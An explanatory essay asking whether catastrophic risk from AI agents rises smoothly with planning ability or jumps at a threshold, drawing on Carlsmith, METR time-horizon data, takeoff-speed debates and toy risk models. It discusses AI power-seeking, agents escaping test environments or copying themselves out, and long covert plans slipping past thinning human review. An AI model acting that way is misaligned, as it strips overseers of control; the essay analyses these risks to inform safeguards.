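# Does catastrophic danger from AI agents begin at a threshold of planning ability?

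## What is agentic planning, and what would a danger threshold in it be?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with tools, that takes actions such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Agents differ in how long a task they can finish, how often they succeed and how much human help they need.

Researchers disagree about how improvement in these respects affects the risk of catastrophe, which in this debate usually means something as bad as humanity permanently losing power to AI systems. On the continuity view, the risk rises smoothly with planning ability. On the threshold view, at some level a small further gain in ability brings a large rise in risk. Proposed levels include the point where an agent can pay for its own copies, where AI research runs without people, and where nobody can stop an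 agent any more. Comparing the two views requires first defining "planning ability" and what it would mean for danger to begin somewhere on that scale.

### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Open Philanthropy, 2021) defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans towards objectives on the basis of a model of the world. One of Carlsmith's examples is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. She has some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and chooses the actions whose outcomes best fit her objectives. A machine doesn't have to follow this procedure literally to meet the definition, but its behaviour must be close enough that an observer can predict it by assuming that it does.

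In some respects this is a low bar. The objectives needn't be long-term, and the system needn't plan all the time or be able to modify itself. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, passes, because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. A thermostat fails. So does a language model that merely writes out a business plan on request, since it doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions. (Put the same model in a loop where it writes a plan and then acts on it, as current agents do, and it's hard to see why it wouldn't pass.)

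Carlsmith treats all this as a matter of degree. In a footnote, he places similarity to human planning on a spectrum with several dimensions, including how sophisticated and flexible the plans and models are. He adds that the line between planning and instinct quickly blurs, because all complex thought consists of simple steps.

AlphaGo also shows that planning alone isn't dangerous, since it models nothing beyond the Go board. Carlsmith's argument therefore concerns planners with two further properties. The first is strategic awareness, which means the system's model of the world is good enough to predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The second is advanced capability, which means it beats the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Such a planner would have a reason to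 seek power, because power helps with almost any objective.

He writes that strategic awareness also comes in degrees, and he admits that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise. He has not heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for a system to be risky, and he doubts one exists. This claim is weaker than the continuity view, because even if no single test separates risky systems from safe ones, risk could still rise sharply at a point that depends on a combination of abilities and on the circumstances.

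### Length, reliability and independence

The usual measure of length comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that ranged from a second's work to 30 hours. They had AI agents attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

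p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is ½, so h is the agent's 50% *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

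METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works unattended, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

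The number of actions an agent takes would be a poor measure of its planning ability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A run may also be long only because the agent kept failing.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents' time horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed a simple explanation, that an agent runs the same risk of making a mistake that makes it fail in each minute of the task, counted in human time. The chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the failure rate probably falls as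 a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison across different tasks can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task were constant.

Catastrophic risk may depend on much higher success rates, since one mistake can expose a long covert plan. Measurements are weakest at these rates. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

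An agent is independent to the extent that people no longer have to specify its tasks, check its work or step in when it gets stuck. Its independence depends partly on the permissions people grant, so it can change overnight while the model stays the same. It also varies a lot by type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still described people as central to the work.

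These differences make any single figure for "planning ability" unreliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam put the 80% horizon on real tasks inside AI companies at about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 at OpenAI. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, he gave four hours on METR's benchmark. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled testers who are new to the task, and an insider may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the gap is larger than this difference in speed can explain.

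METR also could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the task suite it used until the autumn of 2026. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

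### Three things people call a threshold

A *capability jump* is a sudden rise in what a system can do, compared with the earlier trend. A short-sighted child who gets her first glasses can read the blackboard that same afternoon. Her ability has jumped, but the jump doesn't trigger a tipping point, and nobody had set a threshold beforehand.

A *critical point* is a value at which a smooth change in a cause brings an abrupt change in the outcome. Someone leans back in a chair, one degree at a time. For a while the chair drops back onto four legs whenever he stops pushing, and then one more degree puts him on the floor. The cause never jumped, and the tipping angle is where it is whether or not anyone has marked it. (Growth that feeds on itself, as in an epidemic, has critical points as well.)

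A *decision threshold* is a line that people draw on a scale to trigger an action. A driver who passes a speed camera set to 50 at 51 gets a fine, although a crash at 51 is hardly worse than one at 50. AI developers draw such lines too. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* by 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have certain safeguards ready by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic's choice of that point doesn't imply that anything abrupt happens there.

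People sometimes set a limit because they believe there is a critical point. The posted weight limit on a bridge, for example, is well below the load at which engineers expect the bridge to give way, so you can't infer the breaking load from the sign.

The threshold and continuity views disagree about how risk depends on ability, which is a separate question from how fast ability grows. If a new model does far better than the trend predicted, that is not evidence against the continuity view, because risk may have risen a lot simply because ability did. Ability can also grow steadily and still pass a critical point.

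### What "danger begins" could mean

Danger could begin at the lowest level of ability at which a catastrophe is possible, or at the level at which its probability becomes intolerable. Similarly, a single small beer could in principle cause a driver to crash, but the amount that makes driving unacceptable is much larger.

Carlsmith's conditions are closer to the "possible at all" sense. He chose them to be necessary for risk rather than sufficient, and says they include some systems that might not be very threatening. An onset defined this way is hard to use in practice, because nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-billion probability from zero.

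A threshold in the "intolerable" sense depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and any rising risk curve has one, even a straight line. Someone who holds the continuity view can therefore consistently say that AI agents become too dangerous at a definite level of ability while denying that the risk changes abruptly there.

### Three invented risk curves

Suppose planning ability runs from 0 to 100, and risk is the yearly probability of a catastrophe if safeguards stay as they are. All the numbers below are made up. On the straight line, each point of ability adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. The S-shaped curve is 10% × σ((A − 60)/4), where A is ability and σ is the logistic function. The step is zero below an ability of 60 and 10% at 60 or above.

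| Ability | Straight line | Steep S-shape | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.00% | 0% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.00% | 0% |
| 40 | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.76% | 0% |
| 55 | 5.5% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 60 | 6% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 65 | 6.5% | 7.8% | 10% |
| 80 | 8% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 10.0% | 10% |

The three curves give the same risk at both ends, to within rounding, and differ almost everywhere in between. At an ability of 40, the straight line gives by far the highest risk, so the threshold view isn't always the more pessimistic one. If people will tolerate a risk of 1% a year, they have to stop at an ability of 10 on the straight line, about 51 on the S-shape and just short of 60 on the step. A gain from 55 to 60 adds half a percentage point of risk on the straight line, almost three points on the S-shape and the full ten on the step.

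The curves also differ in how much warning they give. On the S-shaped curve, risk grows roughly twelvefold between 30 and 40 and by nearly the same factor between 40 and 50, so anyone who could measure it would see the danger growing. But it would be hard to measure, because the risk at 40 amounts to about one catastrophe in 1,500 years. The step curve gives no such warning, because there is no risk to measure until 60.

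The size of the gains between models also matters, because a large jump in ability can make a steep curve behave like a critical point. If each new model adds one point of ability, developers have time to react as risk rises along the S-shaped curve. If each adds 20, ability goes from 40 to 60 to 80 and risk goes from 0.07% to 5% to 9.9%, which is a step for practical purposes.

Steepness also depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This means that equal distances on a time-horizon scale don't represent equal gains in ability. Stretching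 the scale enough between 50 and 70 would turn the S-shape in the table into a straight line, but no amount of stretching would remove the step. For the S-shape, the most useful scale is probably calendar time or model releases, since that determines how long people have to respond.

### Why the shape matters for safeguards

If risk follows the straight line, safeguards can grow in proportion to ability. Falling five points behind adds half a percentage point of yearly risk, which is bad but recoverable, and developers can learn from smaller failures along the way. If risk follows the step, safeguards have to work before ability reaches 60, because being five points late would mean facing the full 10% yearly risk.

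Guessing the wrong shape is dangerous either way. Developers who expect a step at 60 and hold back their safeguards until 59 would already be running a risk of 5.9% a year if risk actually rises in a straight line. Those who expect a straight line and add safeguards gradually could have only 60% of them finished when they reach a step.

Preparing for a threshold also requires knowing how far away it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and included the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time barely changed, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 40 hours could then have a true horizon as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. If horizons double every four months, as in METR's earlier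 plot, that error equals about five months of progress, and safeguards meant to precede a threshold would have to be ready at least that much earlier.

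## Why might risk rise smoothly with planning ability?

People who expect risk to rise smoothly usually rely on one or more of three claims: that AI systems improve without sudden jumps, that the harm they do grows with the autonomy people grant them, and that they gradually reduce people's influence over their societies and institutions.

### AI systems improve without jumps

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do, will probably be gradual. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and it would already affect the world almost as much. Anyone who expects a sudden change therefore has to explain why the last small improvement would matter so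 much more than earlier ones.

Christiano thinks this reasoning has a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The best counterargument he knows is that humans vastly outcompete chimpanzees, which suggests that a slightly worse version of a general intelligence may be of little use. He replies that evolution never selected chimps for things like doing science, whereas AI developers try to make every version as useful as possible. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff, in which AI leaps ahead abruptly, at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

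Google DeepMind relies on a related assumption in its safety plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort.

Shah and colleagues argue, in part, that thousands of researchers work on many separate problems and solve them at different times. Suppose an AI system has 100 skills, and each switches on suddenly at a random moment over ten years. In most years, between 7 and 13 skills would switch on, so the total would climb fairly steadily. The total climbs this way only if the jumps are mostly independent. A new training method that switched on 50 skills at once would make the total jump, which Shah and colleagues consider unlikely but don't rule out.

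They also argue that when a task needs several skills, a breakthrough in one of them achieves little until the others catch up. But this means that risk could still jump when an agent gains the last skill it lacks. A burglar who can pick locks and drive the getaway car steals nothing until he also learns to disable the alarm.

Their view has some historical support. They cite a survey of past technologies that found several sudden advances, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but it took an extensive search to find them. They also point out that scores on broad AI benchmarks have mostly risen predictably with computing power.

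Their plans can tolerate some surprises, provided these are rare, affect only a narrow ability, and don't take a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step. The last condition matters particularly for planning, because the harms they worry about most depend on carrying out complex plans, and a model that has only just acquired an ability usually can't use it reliably enough for that.

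The objection that Shah and colleagues find most convincing is that AI might have its own thresholds. For instance, some level of coherent reasoning could unlock many new abilities at once. They reply that other fields have thresholds too, yet sudden progress in those fields is rare. That is a fair reply about capability jumps, but it doesn't settle whether danger has a critical point, because danger also depends on how the world responds to an ability.

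### Early failures and growing defences

If AI systems improve gradually, the first ones to attempt something dangerous will probably be bad at it. An agent that is poor at breaking out of its test environment will leave traces or get stuck, and its developers can fix the weakness it tried to exploit before a better agent comes along. Shah and colleagues therefore prepare for the abilities they can foresee over the next few rounds of scaling, testing their assumptions as they go, rather than trying to design safeguards that would hold against an arbitrarily capable AI. For example, developers can make test environments more secure before models can copy themselves out.

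Releasing models in stages helps because users may discover abilities that the company missed. Defenders can also use the new models. For example, if AI gets better at finding holes in software, the people who maintain the software can use it to look for the same holes.

All this requires people to act on the warnings. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) agree that failures give companies a reason not to deploy more autonomous systems, but they think hype and investment usually outweigh that reason. They point to repeated cycles in which companies deployed flawed systems, saw them fail and deployed more.

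A warning can also come too late to be useful. Shah and colleagues note that someone outside the lab might find a new way of prompting or equipping a model that makes it much more capable. If the technique works on models already on sale, every customer gets the new ability at once, before any safety team has tested it.

### Smooth progress can still be too fast

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, compares gradual AI progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but you still wouldn't want to ski down. The essay discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson, who expects it to take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and at most another year to reach significantly superhuman AI.

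The word "slow" has caused some confusion in this debate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries. Christiano has a much quicker process in mind, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy currently takes more than 20 years to double.

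*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that even steady technical progress could fail this test, because AI may make up too little of the economy for its growth to show in the total. Suppose AI's output starts at 0.1% of the world total and triples every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. After four years, total output is only about 20% larger, but after eight it is nearly eight times its starting size. This only just counts as a slow takeoff, because the first four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If AI's output instead grows fivefold each year, the one-year doubling starts before any four-year doubling has finished, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI's growth rate never changes.

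Shah and colleagues make no claim about how smoothly abilities will rise over calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could rise sharply, and the abilities of new models with it. Ability would then jump when plotted against the date, even though it followed an ordinary trend when plotted against research effort. They hope that AI will also do much of the safety work by then, so that preparation speeds up too.

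This might work for safeguards that consist mostly of research, but others take a fixed amount of time. A hospital doesn't replace its old software sooner because an AI company has automated its own research. If agents' time horizons double every four months, a defence that takes 18 months to build will arrive when horizons are about 23 times longer than when the work began. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* sensibly concludes that slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall but isn't unambiguously safer.

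### Harm grows with the autonomy people grant

An AI system can only do damage where it's able to act, so its abilities are only part of what matters. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. A system has more agency the less its users have to specify how to reach a goal, the more directly it affects the world without a person in between, the more it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. In their example of a literature review, a person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so its user loses the chance to decide which papers matter.

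Harm might grow with autonomy because people have fewer chances to intervene. But less supervision also makes a system cheaper to run, and freedom to choose its own methods lets it find solutions that people would miss. Companies that limit autonomy may lose business to those that don't, and armies may fear falling behind their rivals, so both have reasons to keep granting more autonomy.

Many of the resulting harms are small and slow. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also worry about systems that recommend videos or posts and learn to maximise long-term engagement. Such a system has an incentive to shift its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Each recommendation does little harm, but the harm can add up across a platform as large as Facebook, which had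 nearly three billion users.

Whether harm rises in a straight line depends on the kind of harm, and Chan and colleagues don't claim that it does. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake in every 1,000 actions, and a human reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions she checks. The table shows what happens as the company reviews a smaller share of actions, chosen at random. The last column gives the chance that a harmful ten-action plan goes through, if catching any one of the actions would stop it.

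| Share of actions nobody reviews | Harmful mistakes that get through, per 1,000 actions | Chance that a ten-action plan gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.10 | almost 0% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.25% |
| 75% | 0.78 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 39% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

As a company steadily reviews fewer of an agent's actions, individual mistakes increase in proportion to the share left unreviewed. The chance that the agent completes a long plan against its overseers' wishes barely changes at first, then rises sharply. The link between autonomy and harm is therefore a better argument for smooth risk when the danger is many small mistakes than when it is a plan of this kind.

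### Human influence erodes bit by bit

People can lose power without any single AI system seizing it. Chan and colleagues argue that increasingly agentic systems could weaken collective self-governance, which they describe as a community's capacity to decide together how to run itself. Each step may look sensible, as when an office lets software sort applications and then lets it decide the routine ones. After some years, the staff might no longer know how to decide any applications, including the difficult ones.

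In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how this kind of process could end in the loss of civilisation. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic decline in humanity's prospects. She calls it *decisive* if the catastrophe would come as one abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips eliminates humanity because people might switch it off. The risk is *accumulative* if many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some event triggered a collapse from which it couldn't recover.

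Her example of an accumulative catastrophe takes place in 2040. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have wrecked public debate, criminals break into homes through networked appliances, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

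On the decisive path, one system reaches into every part of society and meets no resistance. The accumulative path involves many systems that each damage a limited area, and damage in one area makes other areas more fragile.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, so a local failure can become global, as COVID-19 showed. That's true, but the same connections also let help reach places that need it. Her scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable but gives little reason to think it likely. She calls for simulations to test the idea further.

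She thinks the two kinds of risk also need different oversight. For decisive risks, she proposes central controls on advanced AI development, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, somewhat as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

### Tipping points on the gradual path

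Kasirzadeh's accumulative path is gradual only until the triggering event. She compares a society under growing strain to a glass that shatters as pressure increases. Once a society has passed a critical threshold, she writes, small disturbances can cause rapid, system-wide change.

But even if a collapse is abrupt, the risk of one can rise smoothly. Suppose a society can absorb shocks up to a size of 100, and AI-driven disruptions slowly reduce that limit. If the worst shock of each year varies widely in size, the risk rises smoothly as the limit falls. For example, if the worst shock follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10, the yearly chance of collapse is about 0.005% at a limit of 100, 0.7% at 50 and 14% at 20. If instead the worst shock always lies between 45 and 55, there is no risk while the limit stays above 55, and collapse is certain once it falls below 45.

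Society's ability to repair itself matters too. If AI does three units of damage a year and healthy institutions can repair four, the damage doesn't build up. If it then rises to five for a few years, repairs fall behind, and the weakened institutions may be able to repair only two. Then even a return to three units a year won't stop the decline. Kasirzadeh describes the same mechanism, in which accumulating disruptions make society less able to correct itself, so each new one is more likely to make things worse.

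The critical point in this example is a level of accumulated damage, and agents could push society past it without getting any better at planning. Stopping progress in AI would therefore not necessarily stop the decline. The critical point would also be hard to detect in advance. Kasirzadeh leaves locating such thresholds to later work and lists the search for early warning signals as an open question.

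The possibility of a sudden, decisive catastrophe doesn't necessarily support the threshold view either, because the probability of such a catastrophe could still rise gradually as planning improves. For example, each small improvement might add a tenth of a percentage point to the probability that an AI could seize power in a single day.

### The claims don't depend on one another

Even if AI abilities improve smoothly, harm may not, since a company can remove every human approval step overnight without changing the model. Harm could also rise with autonomy even if progress isn't smooth. Chan and colleagues themselves warn of emergent agency, meaning that a system may become more agentic without anyone having designed it to, and they note that many abilities of language models have appeared only at a certain scale or after a certain point in training.

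People can also lose influence to systems that aren't improving, if they hand over more decisions each year. And they might keep their influence while AI improves smoothly, if voters and courts insist on making particular decisions themselves.

The three claims lead to the continuity view, that risk rises smoothly, only if small changes along the way don't multiply or reinforce themselves. In the examples above, the success rate of ten-action plans rose sharply even though a company relaxed its reviews at a steady pace, and a society under gradually growing strain still passed a point of no return.

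## How could a smooth gain in ability bring an abrupt change in danger?

A smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect when each event can set off more events of the same kind. Rumours spread this way. Suppose everyone who repeats a rumour tells two new people, and each listener has a 45% chance of repeating it. Each repetition then leads to an average of 0.9 more, which is the *reproduction number*, r.

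### When a chain stops dying out

Call the average total number of events T. It consists of the original event plus the r chains that the event starts, and each of those has the same average total as the whole chain:

T = 1 + rT, so T = 1/(1 − r)

When r is 0.9, one event leads to a total of 10, including itself. When r is 0.99, the total is 100. The formula only works for r below one, because at one or above the generations don't shrink and their sum has no limit. At 1.01, the 500th generation is about 145 times as large as the first, while at 0.99 it is less than 1% as large. To raise r from 0.99 to 1.01, listeners only have to repeat the rumour 50.5% of the time instead of 49.5%.

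These are averages, so a single chain can still die out by chance. The table assumes that the rumour never runs out of new listeners.

| Chance that a listener repeats it | r | Average repetitions in all | Chance that one rumour never dies out | Chance that at least one of 100 rumours never dies out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0.9 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 49.5% | 0.99 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
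| 50.5% | 1.01 | no limit | 4% | 98% |
| 55% | 1.1 | no limit | 33% | almost 100% |

Just past the critical point, a single rumour still dies out 96% of the time, so the risk from one attempt starts at that point but rises gradually. With 100 attempts, the risk that at least one spreads rises from zero to near certainty over the same small change in r. The last column is probably more relevant to AI agents, since companies run many copies of the same model.

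Chains can give some warning before r reaches one. Suppose the average total goes from 2.5 to 3.3, 5 and then 10 over three equal steps in ability. The formula shows that r went from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the next step would reach the critical point, though someone who looked only at the totals might expect about 20. This warning is useful only if people can count the events in a chain and r keeps rising at the same pace.

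Real chains also end eventually, because they run out of listeners, uranium or computers. The danger depends on how much harm they do first. Some of the thresholds proposed for AI are points where such a chain could start, including when agents can copy themselves and when AI systems can build better AI systems.

### From Turing's atomic pile to an intelligence explosion

The comparison with nuclear chain reactions is older than the field of AI. Turing (1950) used it in his paper on whether machines can think, when discussing the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, an idea put into a machine produces a response and then dies away, like a neutron entering an atomic pile below the critical size. He thought most human minds were "subcritical" too, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive, but that in a few of them one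 idea may grow into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. Turing was writing about originality rather than danger, and he admitted that the passage wasn't a convincing argument.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument doesn't specify how much better each machine would be. If every improvement were 10% smaller than the one before, the total would be only ten times the first. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later treated Good's argument as a question about how fast a mind's intelligence would grow if it kept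 using that intelligence to improve itself.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to chain reactions in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from METR's finding that agents' time horizons have grown fairly smoothly, and reply that nuclear fission is smooth too. Adding a little uranium to a pile moves the number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above it. The neutrons themselves don't change, but the reaction now runs away instead of dying out.

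The comparison with uranium shows that smooth progress in ability is no evidence against a critical point in its effects, but not that AI has such a point. Physicists know what multiplies in uranium and can measure how fast. Anyone who applies the comparison to AI has to identify what multiplies in AI and give a reason to think that r could exceed 1.

### Human and chimpanzee brains

Yudkowsky and Soares think human evolution gives a reason to expect that a smooth gain in ability could bring an abrupt change in danger. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and no special module for engineering. It differs somewhat in wiring, has a more developed prefrontal cortex, and is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. They argue that if a somewhat larger version of the same brain could make that much difference, a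 somewhat larger AI probably could too.

They say they don't know what made the difference in humans. It may have been language, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that each had to become good enough. They also concede that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI models had some knowledge of both from the start. The threshold for AI might instead be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

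Size alone can't be what matters. By the figures Yudkowsky and Soares cite, one of them unofficial, AI models grew about a thousandfold, or more than six triplings, between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The models became far more useful, but none pulled away from the rest as humans did from other apes. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that some other piece was still missing, and they may be right. But an argument that doesn't name the missing piece is very hard to test, because further smooth progress would never count against it.

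Christiano's reply, that evolution never selected chimps for abilities like science, implies that selection pressures later changed. Once such abilities became useful to our ancestors, selection favoured them and progress was quick. He expects no similar change in AI development. *Changing selection pressures argument* traces the argument to a blog post he wrote in 2018 and its name to the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

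In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo criticised the argument but wrote that doing so had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Much depends on how well AI developers can plan for the long term. Evolution couldn't select a trait for benefits that would appear only 10,000 generations later. Developers can plan, but a company that trains its models for what customers want this year could still overlook a simple change that would make the models much more capable.

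In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. One plausible reason is the transmission of culture. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on 90% of what it knows. Knowledge then levels off at 10 units, by the same formula as before. At 99% it levels off at 100, and at 100% it never levels off. A slightly better memory or a slightly richer language could therefore have had an enormous effect on our ancestors. But AI models already learn from what earlier generations wrote down, so they may have no such threshold left to cross.

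AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that none of the arguments for a large jump is convincing, given how rare such jumps are in technology, but it treats the question as open. This conclusion is about jumps in ability, not critical points in danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case doesn't depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. Someone can therefore accept the continuity view and still be as pessimistic as they are. They care about thresholds because a threshold would leave people less time to react. Their example is that hominids took millions of years to get "halfway to the moon" and two days to finish the trip.

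### Long plans become feasible quickly, but not at a critical point

Danger might also rise abruptly because a catastrophe would probably take a long plan, and small gains in reliability add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the plan, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the number of steps it completes half the time:

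n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing a 1,000-step plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | about 7 | almost 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 99% |

No row of the table is special. Each time the agent eliminates nine-tenths of its remaining errors, it can complete plans about ten times longer. But a 1,000-step plan goes from almost certain to fail to likely to succeed while success per step rises by less than one percentage point, which could easily look like a threshold to someone who tracks only the first column.

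When p is close to one, the number of steps is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), which resembles the formula for chains. Both results grow without limit as p or the reproduction number approaches one. But p is a probability, so unlike a reproduction number it can't exceed one, and there is no range above one where plans start to behave differently.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula and then tested how far models could get on a very simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number for each, and had it keep a running total as words came in. The model only had to look up numbers and add them, which took no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but in one test even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

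In another test, models could reason before answering and had to add up as many numbers as possible in one go. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the steps were independent, this would mean success rates of about 99.99% and 99.81% per step. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would then account for an 18-fold difference in the number of steps.

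Ord's half-life model applies the same reasoning to human working time instead of steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* gives the example of an agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, and so a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), and doubling the horizon replaces that probability with its square root.

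A harmful plan might take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete it 0.1% of the time. If the agent's horizon doubled four times, its success rate would rise to 3%, 18%, 42% and then 65%. With horizons doubling every four months, that would take 16 months, which could surprise a government that reviews its rules every two years, even though the curve has no critical point.

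### Repairing errors faster than they spread

In both models, an agent can't recover from a mistake. In practice, it might notice that a file is missing and recreate it, or it might not notice and make further mistakes as a result.

Sinha and colleagues found evidence that mistakes can lead to more mistakes in this way. The more wrong answers they inserted into a model's record of its earlier turns, the more new mistakes it made. Larger models were just as vulnerable. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, possibly because they didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

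If errors cause more errors, they have a reproduction number, the average number of new errors that each one causes directly. An agent lowers this number by repairing errors sooner. Suppose a new error arises once every 100 steps, and each unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of causing another. The agent can cope with a few errors at once but fails when it has 20.

| Chance of repairing each error, per step | Further errors caused by each error | Average steps before the agent fails |
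| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 1.67 | 360 |
| 4% | 1.25 | 640 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 2,000 |
| 6% | 0.83 | 14,000 |
| 8% | 0.63 | 1.3 million |

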